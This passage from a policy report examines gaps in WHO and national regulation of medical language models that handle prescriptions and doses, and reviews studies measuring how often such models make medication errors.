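In the same guidance, WHO left its concerns about AI in drug development to a "forthcoming" publication. This was very probably WHO's *Benefits and risks of using artificial intelligence for pharmaceutical development and delivery* (2024), a discussion paper from the same expert group and lead writer. "Delivery" in the title mostly means supply and marketing, not a nurse giving the medicine or a patient taking it.

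WHO's guidance covers the use of AI in drug development and after a medicine reaches the market. In one example, researchers in Canada and the United States trained a program on about 7,500 compounds, used it to screen 6,680 molecules and found a possible new antibiotic, abaucin. In clinical trials, companies use AI to recruit patients, choose which doses to test and predict serious adverse events. After approval, AI can help sort reports of harm, monitor the refrigeration of vaccines and forecast shortages. WHO worries most that companies will use AI for the most profitable diseases and patients, and neglect everyone else.

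Between them, the two documents contain the following on the tasks that matter for medication safety:

| Topic | Guidance on large models | Paper on pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | Clerical task in one chapter, higher-risk function in another | Companies use prescription data to plan marketing |
| Dosing | Nothing | Choosing doses for trials; matching an antidepressant and its dose to one patient |
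| Drug interactions | Nothing | AI could detect them in safety data |
| Contraindications | Nothing | AI could detect "drug–disease interactions" in safety data |
| Medication errors | Nothing | AI could detect them in safety data |
| Adverse drug events | Vaccine injuries, as a precedent for compensation | Predicting them in trials and finding them after approval |
| Pharmacists | Nothing | Nothing |

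The paper on pharmaceuticals mostly describes AI as a way to find harm that medicines have caused. WHO has built one such tool, which searches online discussions for adverse events after COVID-19 vaccination. The paper hardly discusses the possibility that AI might cause a medication error.

The gap in WHO's guidance is clearest where it comes close to discussing medication errors. WHO says large language models could educate patients and help them keep taking their medicines. Its concerns about this and other marketing uses are improper influence on medical professionals, inappropriate use of medicines, distorted markets and loss of privacy. They do not include a chatbot telling a patient the wrong dose. WHO also describes software that identifies a person and their prescribed treatment and confirms whether they have taken it. A mistake could lead a patient to take a second dose, but WHO's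 concern is surveillance. In another example, a company uses a patient's medical history, genetic data and cultured brain cells to choose an antidepressant and its dosage. WHO worries that only a privileged few will be able to afford such treatment, and does not discuss what happens if the dosage is wrong.

The paper's safety section warns that untested algorithms in drug development can endanger patients and that someone could use AI to design poisons. In one experiment, an algorithm identified 40,000 toxic compounds in less than six hours.

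One passage in WHO's guidance comes close to a real requirement. WHO expects that AI could generate the standard wording of a medicine's package information, including the official summary for prescribers, which gives doses and contraindications. It says there "must" be human oversight, review and quality assurance of any document that AI helps to produce during drug development. This is sensible, because an error in the official summary could reach every prescriber. But the duty falls on the company preparing the documents, not on the maker of a chatbot that later paraphrases them for a patient.

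WHO says the paper does not address AI in medical devices, although many of the same principles apply. Software that recommends a dose for a particular patient may well count as a medical device, depending on national rules. The maker of a dosing assistant would therefore find general advice about devices in the guidance on large models, but no advice about safe dosing in either document. WHO says it "may" develop further ethics guidance on AI in the development and delivery of medicines.

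### The medication safety documents

WHO's patient safety unit could have addressed AI through its work on medication safety. On 7 March 2024, seven weeks after the guidance on large models came out, WHO launched the systematic review by Panagioti and colleagues and a policy brief under its Medication Without Harm campaign. In the brief, WHO sorts its proposed solutions into four domains: patients and the public, health and care workers, medicines as products, and the systems and practices of medication. It applies them to the campaign's three priorities. AI is not one of the domains or priorities, though prescribing software would fit easily under systems and practices.

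The brief supports WHO's broader *Global patient safety action plan 2021–2030* (2021), which aims to eliminate avoidable harm in health care. The plan came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and WHO later wrote that in 2021 there was no evidence that generative AI would become widely available so soon. The plan could encourage or caution against AI in general, but it could hardly set conditions for a chatbot that recommends doses. A passing reference to AI in any of the campaign's documents would not set such conditions either.

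The way WHO divides its work may partly explain the omission. Its ethics and digital health staff led the guidance on large models. The guidance's acknowledgements list nobody from the patient safety unit, whose head, Neelam Dhingra, co-authored the systematic review. The paper on pharmaceuticals involved staff who work on health products, but it too lists nobody from patient safety.

### Has WHO identified the problem itself?

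In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) test whether language models avoid unsafe drug choices. They write in their introduction that the spread of medical systems based on LLMs "complicates regulatory oversight of medication safety, as emphasized in recent WHO reports". Their only source for this is reference 17, a systematic review by Panagioti and colleagues.

The review by Panagioti and colleagues very probably does not support the statement. It measures how often medicines harm patients, how badly, and at which step of care. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes it as a study of the frequency, severity and characteristics of medication harm. MIC News' *A global perspective of preventable harms related to medication* (2024) highlights the difference between richer and poorer countries, the drugs most often involved and the riskiest medical settings. Neither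 summary mentions software or its regulation.

The latest period for which the review reports a rate of harm is 2020 to 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so studies from those years could not have shown how language models affect the oversight of medicines. Even if the reviewers mention AI in passing, that would not show that WHO has emphasised the problem in several reports.

Zhao and colleagues would have done better to cite the guidance on large models. There, WHO warns that current laws are unlikely to be enough to manage these models, and that regulators in low- and middle-income countries are already overwhelmed by their work on pharmaceuticals. These passages support a claim about regulation in general, but they don't show that WHO has singled out medication safety.

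The mistake is in a background sentence and does not affect the test, which found that models often chose unsafe drugs. But it matters to anyone arguing that WHO has recognised a gap. Judging by these documents, outside researchers inferred the gap, and WHO has not announced it.

### The argument for specific guidance

The argument that medical language models need guidance specific to medicines has three premises:

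1. WHO sets no medication-specific requirements for language models.
2. Medicines pose hazards that general requirements miss.
3. National rules do not fill the hole.

The argument depends on all of its premises. If general requirements caught every hazard, specific ones would be redundant, and if national regulators already had good rules for medicines, WHO would have little to add. National rules vary, so the third premise may be true in one country and false in another. The conclusion that WHO in particular should write the guidance also assumes that governments would use it.

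The first premise is accurate if it is narrowed slightly to say that WHO sets no medication-specific requirements for models that recommend, write or check a patient's prescriptions. This depends on what counts as a requirement, which can reasonably be defined as a condition that a product can pass or fail. The higher burden of proof for prescriptions does not meet this definition, because WHO never describes the proof. Human review of drug documentation does, but it applies to companies developing medicines. None of the six principles of 2021 is specific to medicines, and neither are the main topics of the 2023 advice to regulators, such as validation, data quality and privacy.

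### Do general duties already cover medicines?

A defender of WHO could accept all of this but argue that it doesn't matter, because a wrong dose is an inaccurate answer and WHO's guidance already addresses those. The duties WHO sets out on current training data, proof of performance and unsuitable settings all apply to a dosing tool. In the paper on pharmaceuticals, WHO also repeats its recommendation that all algorithms be rigorously tested in the settings where people will use them.

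Some of WHO's general advice fits medicines well. WHO warns that models trained on adults may not work for children. It wants developers to keep children's data separate in training and testing, and to state the ages for which a product is suitable. Many children's doses depend on body weight, so this advice addresses a serious dosing hazard, although WHO does not name it. WHO also warns that a model may recommend a treatment suited only to rich countries, which would include a drug that local pharmacies cannot obtain. If WHO wrote special rules for medicines, specialists in surgery, radiology and mental health could reasonably ask for their own.

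Medication errors fall within the general duties WHO sets out, but a company can fulfil those duties, at least on paper, without testing for the errors that matter most.

WHO's AI guidance does not define a medication error, so a regulator who relied on it alone would have trouble rejecting a test that only checks whether a model names a suitable drug. Suppose a firm runs this test on its prescribing assistant, using 1,000 old cases, and reports 97% accuracy. A second firm also tests its assistant on 1,000 old cases, but it checks the dose, frequency, allergies, interactions, kidney function and follow-up tests as well, and reports 80%. The second assistant may well be safer despite its lower score.

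WHO lists "incomplete" responses among the risks of these models, but its recommendation on responsibility after release refers to "inaccurate, false or toxic content" and doesn't mention incomplete content. Suppose a model gives the usual dose of trimethoprim for a urinary infection and fails to notice that the patient takes methotrexate. Everything in its answer could be true, yet the combination could kill her. A court might or might not treat such an omission as an inaccuracy. This is a large gap for medicines in particular, because failures of monitoring are often omissions.

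Average error rates can also mislead. WHO wants audits to report results by type of user, but for a prescribing model, breaking them down by drug and by kidney function would often be more useful. A model that makes one error in every thousand prescriptions sounds safe, but less so if most of its errors involve methotrexate or insulin. WHO offers its categories only as examples, so a regulator could add these, though the guidance doesn't suggest them.

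WHO has already written specific guidance for at least one use of AI, though it is reasonable to worry that every specialty would want its own rules. In 2021 WHO published advice on how to train, validate and evaluate AI for cervical cancer screening. Medicines are a much broader subject. A single document could not cover every drug, but it could define the errors that a test should count and list the high-risk drugs that need separate results.

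WHO could do this without rewriting its general guidance by issuing one of the target product profiles it already recommends. A profile for prescribing assistants could require tests on patients with weak kidneys and patients who take many medicines. It could also settle the confusion over clerical work by stating which parts of a prescription the model may fill in.

The first premise therefore holds despite the objection, though the gap it describes is fairly narrow. WHO tells governments to make companies prove that their products work, but leaves governments to decide what would prove that a model handles medicines safely. A country with an experienced device regulator may be able to work this out itself. The omission is more serious for countries that rely on WHO because their own regulators lack the staff to design such tests.

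## When a medical language model counts as a medical device

National rules can make up for what WHO's guidance leaves out only where a regulator has authority over the product. For software, this is usually the medical device regulator, whose authority depends mainly on the product's intended purpose.

### What the maker says a product is for

British law defines intended purpose as the use the maker intends according to the product's labelling, instructions and promotional materials. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) reproduces the definition in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), its guidance on software that listens to consultations. The EU's definition is nearly the same but also covers sales statements and the maker's clinical evaluation. The American term is "intended use", which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also infer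 from a product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. In all three places, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, unless an exemption applies.

Two programs with identical code can therefore have different legal status. MHRA gives the example of a scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes a summary for the doctor to correct. The scribe isn't a medical device if its maker sells it purely as an administrative aid, but it is one if the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

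A maker can't undo such claims with a disclaimer. In another of MHRA's examples, the maker says its scribe only summarises, but its sales material promotes an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses or treatments. That product is a device, despite an on-screen warning that the insights do not replace traditional methods.

A useful statement of intended purpose is narrow. In *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices*, the NHS advises developers to cover the device's structure and function, the patients, the users and the setting. For example, a firm might write that rheumatologists in hospital clinics use its software to draft methotrexate orders for adults with rheumatoid arthritis. A regulator then knows which patients a test has to include. In *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), the MHRA treats an inadequate statement as a potentially serious failure, partly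 because ambiguity makes it hard to collect enough clinical evidence.

Language models also produce outputs that their makers did not intend, as MHRA acknowledges in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a workshop in its regulatory sandbox for medical AI. For example, a scribe might add a dose that nobody mentioned. MHRA holds that unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, although makers should design the product to keep to its stated one. The scribe would probably stay outside device law, and the doctor who signs the order would be the main protection against the invented dose. A product that keeps to its purpose at launch may also stop doing so later. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that an LLM product's behaviour can shift significantly through the model alone.

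### The American exemption for decision support

Since 2016, US law has excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a particular patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them to be exempt:

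1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

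Some of FDA's examples show how small differences between medication programs can change their status under these criteria. Digoxin is a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be exempt. Software that estimates whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific answer and the decision is urgent. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so a program that suggests diabetes treatment could lose its exemption when its maker connects it to the monitor.

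The third criterion covers only professionals, and FDA counts pharmacists and nurses among them. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. FDA's examples include a program that calculates mealtime insulin doses for a diabetic patient.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that makers identify the required inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, report the results of clinical studies, and show the user when data are missing. A conventional interaction checker can display the passage in the drug's official instructions that triggered its warning. An LLM that answers from its training alone has no such passage, and if a pharmacist asks for its reasons, it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Connecting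 the model to a drug reference and quoting the relevant entry would help considerably, except in an emergency, when FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to check.

FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The current version is more lenient towards software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. Such software still fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This protects the maker less than the exemption would, because the product remains a device and FDA could change its policy without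 a change in the law.

It is also unclear how far the policy extends to doses. Rheumatologists start methotrexate at weekly doses that often range from 7.5 mg to 15 mg, so a program that proposes 15 mg is choosing among several appropriate options. The policy, read literally, would not cover that program. But one of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, even though several antibiotics can often treat the same infection, so FDA may not read its wording so strictly.

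### The European software rule and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for software whose recommendations a professional can review. General-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in a hospital. But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The program does not have to act on the patient's body to qualify.

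Devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in order of increasing risk. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put almost any dosing tool in class III, since a wrong dose of a drug such as methotrexate can kill. In practice, under official EU guidance, the class also depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences the decision, which puts many products in a lower class. Makers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body.

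That certificate also determines whether the AI Act's strictest rules for products apply. Under the Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most medication tools that count as devices would therefore be high-risk. Their makers will have to control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity, in addition to the duties on logs, oversight and risk management.

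These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law moved the deadline for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* shows, and the Slovenian regulator's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the same new date. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or policing, have an earlier deadline of 2 December 2027. Until August 2028, the maker of a prescribing assistant has to comply with European device law but not with the high-risk part of the AI Act.

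### The British statement and the 2026 guidance

WHO's 2024 guidance quotes MHRA's March 2023 statement, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*. MHRA said that a general-purpose LLM is "unlikely to qualify" as a medical device if its developer does not claim that people can use it for a medical purpose. An LLM probably does qualify if a company develops, adapts or directs it towards medical purposes, or if its developer makes medical claims for it.

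MHRA admitted that compliance might be difficult. A firm that builds a device on somebody else's open-source model may not have the documentation that device standards require. MHRA did not accept this as a reason for exemption, since the requirements exist to ensure that devices are safe and effective.

The MHRA's July 2026 guidance is more useful for prescriptions. Software that turns a consultation into structured data, including medication lists and order sets for a clinician to confirm, is not a device if its maker does not intend it to derive or recommend anything new. Software that suggests treatments is a device, and so is software that places orders without a clinician's review. WHO did not make this distinction when it listed automated prescriptions under clerical work. The MHRA guidance covers only Great Britain, because Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

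British law classifies such software more leniently than EU law. Its classes come from an older EU directive, and the rule MHRA cites for class IIa covers devices for diagnosis. Software that proposes a dose but diagnoses nothing may well fall into class I, where makers generally declare their own compliance. The same software would need an outside certificate in the EU.

### Four products under three sets of rules

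A parent might ask a general chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a 12 kg toddler. A usual dose is 100 mg, which in the US is 5 ml of the ordinary children's liquid but only 2.5 ml of the concentrated infant drops. If the chatbot answers "5 ml" and the parent has the drops, the child gets twice the intended dose. One such dose would seldom do serious harm, but repeated overdosing can damage the kidneys, especially in a dehydrated child. None of the three systems currently treats the chatbot as a device if its developer makes no medical claims. A dose-calculating app marketed to parents would count as a device in all three, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

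The second product is an LLM that checks prescriptions for interactions and reports to a pharmacist. It could go unregulated in the US if it quotes current drug labels and the pharmacist has time to read them. In the EU it is a device if it uses the patient's data, because it does what the program in the 2017 case did. The same is very probably true in Great Britain, whose device law implements the directive the court was interpreting. A tool that only retrieves the reference entry for two named drugs would probably not be a device in the EU or Great Britain, since the pharmacist uses her own knowledge to apply the entry.

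A note-taking tool that drafts medication orders is harder to classify. If it only records what the doctor dictated, it is probably not a device anywhere. If it supplies a dose that the doctor left out, it is recommending treatment, which makes it a device in the EU and Great Britain. It would also be a device in the US unless it offered a list of options and explained them, though FDA might choose not to enforce the rules. The same tool could easily do both, so its maker would have to either prevent it from supplying missing doses or accept regulation.

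The fourth product, a service that renews prescriptions on its own, is a device under the wording of all three systems' rules. It can't use the American exemption because no professional reviews its recommendations, and it closely resembles MHRA's example of software that places orders by itself. Even so, some American states have allowed pilots of such services.

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
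|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot asked for a child's ibuprofen dose | Not a device if the maker makes no medical claims | Not a device if the maker makes no medical claims | Unlikely to be a device if the maker makes no medical claims |
| Interaction checker for pharmacists | Exempt if the pharmacist can review the basis for each warning; otherwise a device | Device if it uses the patient's data; class IIa or higher, and high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 | Very probably a device if it uses the patient's data |
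| Note-taking tool that drafts medication orders | Probably not a device if it only records; if it supplies a dose, usually a device, though FDA may not enforce the rules | Not a device if it only records; if it supplies a dose, class IIa or higher and high-risk from August 2028 | Not a device if it only records; if it supplies a dose, a device, possibly in class I |
| Service that renews prescriptions on its own | Device | Device in class IIa or higher, and high-risk from August 2028 | Device, possibly in class I |

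Regulators therefore have power over the products that companies sell for prescribing, but they use it unevenly. The chatbot is the only one of the four that falls outside all three systems.

### A chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use

The hardest case is a general chatbot whose terms of use say it is not for medical purposes, although a great many people ask it about their medicines. The developer knows this, or could easily find out from its records. Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under FDA oversight, according to a September 2026 MedTech Dive article.

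Some patient advocates want regulators to look at actual use instead. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit organisation for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. WHO partly agrees with the advocates, holding that a developer who does nothing to discourage health use takes on responsibilities for it.

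The main argument for this view is that an overdose is just as harmful however the product was advertised. The present system also gives firms a reason not to state a medical purpose. A firm has to satisfy a device regulator if it builds a children's dosing app, tests it and tells parents what it is for, but not if its chatbot answers the same question untested. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies concentrating on uses, such as administration, that do not trigger device rules.

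The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include developers of general models, asked FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to keep to the statutory definition of "device" and exclude any tool or function that does not meet it. FDA currently takes much the same approach. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency restated in August 2026 that it regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such.

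There are good practical reasons to classify a model by its stated purpose. A rule based purely on use would also cover search engines and encyclopedias, since people look up doses there too. A regulator needs a defined task before it can decide whether a product is accurate enough, and a chatbot has no fixed list of tasks. Developers might also respond to a use-based rule by blocking every question about medicines. That would be worse for a parent who needs a dose at night if the chatbot is usually right and the parent would otherwise have to guess.

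These reasons justify keeping general models as a whole out of device law, but they are weaker for particular functions. Calculating a dose for a named child is a defined task that a regulator could test, and a developer can detect and block such requests if it doesn't want responsibility for them. A reasonable compromise would be to treat that function as a device when the developer knows that many people use it and hasn't seriously tried to prevent this. The rule would not affect search engines that only point to existing pages.

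American law may already allow something like this, because FDA can consider the circumstances in which a company distributes its product. The EU and British definitions depend more on the maker's documents, so legislators would probably have to change those definitions. MHRA tells makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from a product's design and presentation, but that advice appears in guidance on scribes.

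FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not settle when a medical language model counts as a device. It is not guidance, and FDA did not address whether its ideas would require new legal powers. It does offer a good response to the practice of adding warnings to risky advice. According to Innolitics, FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. FDA would also consider that a conversation can begin with general information and drift into telling the user what to do. Both points are relevant to a chatbot that recommends doses, but the paper is about products that are already devices.

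The FDA would have to defend any extension of its powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers already question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice on how to regulate, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Has any regulator authorised one?

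FDA has cleared one device that, according to its maker, combines a language model with a medication function. FDA issued the clearance on 23 December 2025, according to McGuireWoods, and the maker, the American company UpDoc (2026), announced it in June 2026. The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan their clinician set. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared medical software with LLMs that talk to patients.

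Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm does the dosing. The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjustment. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the algorithm works out the next instruction. The same data and plan should always produce the same dose. The model can't invent a new way of dosing insulin, but it could still cause a mistake, for instance by recording a glucose reading of 115 as 150.

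There is some dispute about whether this counts as authorising generative AI. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention language models, only a "Conversation Service". It finds the app substantially equivalent to an older insulin program, d-Nav. The most likely explanation is that FDA regards the app as a conventional dose calculator with a new way of entering data, though the spokesperson may have overlooked UpDoc.

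On either account, FDA has not authorised a device in which a language model itself selects a drug or dose. A few generative AI tools have FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. The ones that MedTech Dive names interpret X-rays or pathology images. European certificates are harder to survey because many separate notified bodies issue them, so a comparable product may already be on sale in Europe.

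## How often language models make medication errors

The case for medicine-specific guidance also depends on medicines posing hazards that general requirements miss. Under WHO's guidance, a maker must prove that its model is accurate, and researchers mostly measure accuracy with medical questions. If models that did well on those questions also handled medicines well, separate medication tests would add little.

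### Reviewing real patients' medicines

The test closest to real practice is probably the study of NHS patients by Normand and colleagues. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, on 300 patients picked from the records of 2.1 million adults. A hundred of these patients had at least one of ten standard warning signs for unsafe prescribing. Another hundred had none but were similar to the first group in age, sex and number of medicines. The last hundred also had none, and the model had flagged half of them. Unusable records reduced the total to 277.

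A clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of these patients, and the model had flagged all of them, for a sensitivity of 100%. It did not flag 59 of the other 71 patients, for a specificity of 83.1%.

Flagging a patient is easier than identifying every problem and proposing the right remedy. Of the 206 patients who needed help, the model correctly identified every problem in 121 and also proposed the right remedy in 71 of those, so it was fully correct for only 34%. Adding the 59 patients it rightly left alone gives 130 fully correct results out of 277, or 46.9%.

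False alarms would also be more common in an ordinary practice, where fewer patients would have a problem than the three quarters who did in this sample. Suppose that 10% of a practice's patients need a change to their medicines. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would correctly flag 100 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 152, so three in five alerts would be false.

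Normand and colleagues counted 178 separate failures. Only 25 were factual, as when the model claimed that a brand of angina tablet contained an opioid. In the other 153, the model mostly knew the relevant pharmacology but applied it badly:

- **It acted on too little information (51 failures).** One patient was taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a real interaction. The model recommended withholding the methotrexate without asking the specialist, which could have caused a serious relapse.
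- **It followed a guideline that did not suit the patient (49).** A frail 80-year-old woman had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model wanted to restart all four.
- **It misunderstood how British care works (30).** A patient took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplication and advised stopping one, although its instructions had warned that such combinations are common.
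- **It chose an unsafe route to a sensible goal (23).** It told a woman to stop amitriptyline at once instead of reducing the dose gradually.

A clinician also judged how much harm each faulty recommendation would cause if someone followed it without checking. About 48% would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One recommendation, to stop a drug that was controlling a patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to be fatal. The rarity of severe harm is encouraging, though reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer chances of a fatal mistake than emergency prescribing does.

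The study probably overstates how well the model detects problems. The only reviewer, a clinician, saw the model's output before making a judgement and may have been swayed by it. When Normand and colleagues reran the model on patients for whom it had first found no problem, it again found none only 63% of the time. They calculated that a model this inconsistent should agree with a fixed set of correct answers about 88% of the time on whether a patient has a problem, but the clinician agreed with it in 96% of cases.

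Other features of the study made the task harder than necessary. The model saw coded entries without the doctors' written notes, and had no drug reference. It was also instructed to act decisively and not simply refer the patient to a specialist. These instructions may explain some of its overconfidence. A well-designed product could do considerably better with the same model.

### Another painkiller at home

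Patients ask chatbots simpler questions, such as whether they can take another tablet yet. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about adult use of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people used US product labels to classify each question as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and agreed on 222. The label for 500 mg paracetamol tablets allows two every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours.

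One person asked whether they could take another 500 mg because the first dose had not worked well enough. The right answer is "ambiguous", since the question doesn't say when they took the first dose. In another case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg twice a day. It had checked the daily total against a 4,000 mg limit but overlooked the 1,000 mg single-dose limit.

Accuracy across the eight models ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%. That is a poor result, since answering "no" every time would score 49.6%, but accuracy is also a bad guide to danger here:

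| Model | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini are almost equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra lost many of its marks by answering "ambiguous" when the label clearly prohibited the dose. This counts as a mistake on the test, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

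Better instructions reduced some errors but made others more common in some models. A checklist that included earlier doses and elapsed time reduced false approvals in all eight models. With it, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but it became so cautious that its accuracy fell to 30.9%. Supplying the label's dosing facts raised accuracy in every model, but six of the eight became worse at recognizing when information was missing.

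Some of the "prohibited" doses would not injure most adults, because the label's limit of 3,000 mg a day for 500 mg tablets is below the general maximum of 4,000 mg. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas a real chatbot could ask when the last dose was. Five of the eight were fairly small models that anyone can download. The results are therefore more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes models make than for estimating how often the leading chatbots make them.

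### Fitting the drug to the patient

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,547 prescribing decisions from the records of 584 American hospital patients. For each decision, the model receives the patient's history up to that moment and must pick the right orders, with dose and route, from a list of about seven.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to generate the wrong options. The model wrote out the reasoning behind the real order, ignored or changed one fact, such as a penicillin allergy, and chose a drug that would have suited a patient who differed only in that fact. A model being tested can therefore reject the wrong drug only by taking that fact into account.

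Eight commercial models that all score above 89% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, did much worse at selecting drugs. Chen and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of selected drugs that were correct with the share of correct drugs that the model selected. F1 ranged from 58.9 for GPT-4o to 77.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 31 for random selection. GPT-5 chose exactly the right set of orders 48.7% of the time, the highest rate among the models.

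Some of the mistakes were elementary. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a type of heparin, for a patient whose record listed a heparin allergy. Chen and colleagues eliminated 85% of such allergy mistakes by repeating the allergy list at the end of the question. The models could evidently identify which drugs to avoid but failed to account for the allergy when it was listed only in a long record.

The scores are somewhat harsh, because the answer key is whatever the hospital's doctors ordered, and another order may have been acceptable. But a physician who checked 95 of the wrong options judged 97% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable.

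*Rx-LLM*, a benchmark from December 2025, tests medication knowledge and pharmacy work with clinician-annotated tasks. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a right answer to a single case in *Rx-LLM* or *RxEval* doesn't prove that the model used the patient's details, since the model may only have learned that the drug is risky. Hou and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of questions in which a single changed fact determines whether a safety rule applies.

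In one question, a 73-year-old man has back pain and a creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, of 52 ml/min. Tramadol, an opioid painkiller, requires a dose reduction when clearance is below 30 ml/min, so he doesn't need one. One medical model initially reached this conclusion, but after further reasoning it reduced the dose.

The 28 models averaged 63.6% accuracy on ordinary questions and 45.1% on paired ones. They did better when a warning applied (57.7%) than when a change in the patient had made it irrelevant (37.1%). Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, but it answered both questions in a pair correctly only 48.3% of the time. Models did well on pregnancy warnings, which are familiar, but poorly on rules that depend on another illness.

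An unnecessary warning is usually less dangerous than a missed one, but it can leave a patient in pain, and a pharmacist who sees too many may start to ignore them. The size of the problem is uncertain because the right answer to many of these questions was "none of the above". Normand and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy on exam questions fell from 85% to 60% when that was made the right answer, so some of the errors may come from the question format.

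The largest differences between models appear in women's health. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) put 47 questions to 22 models and found that the share of answers that showed adequate awareness of contraindications ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers and had to fail any that did not clearly meet the requirement. An answer could therefore fail for not mentioning a contraindication, so the lowest score does not mean that the model recommended a dangerous drug four times in five. Only six questions specifically targeted contraindications or doses, such as the dose of folic acid for a woman taking the epilepsy drug valproate.

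The marking is also not very reliable. When GPT-5.4 marked answers as a check, it gave the same overall grade as the main marker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 52% of the time, with three grades to choose from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested, and it came second, behind another Claude model. But the two markers ranked the models in much the same order, so the large differences between models are probably real even if the percentages are not exact.

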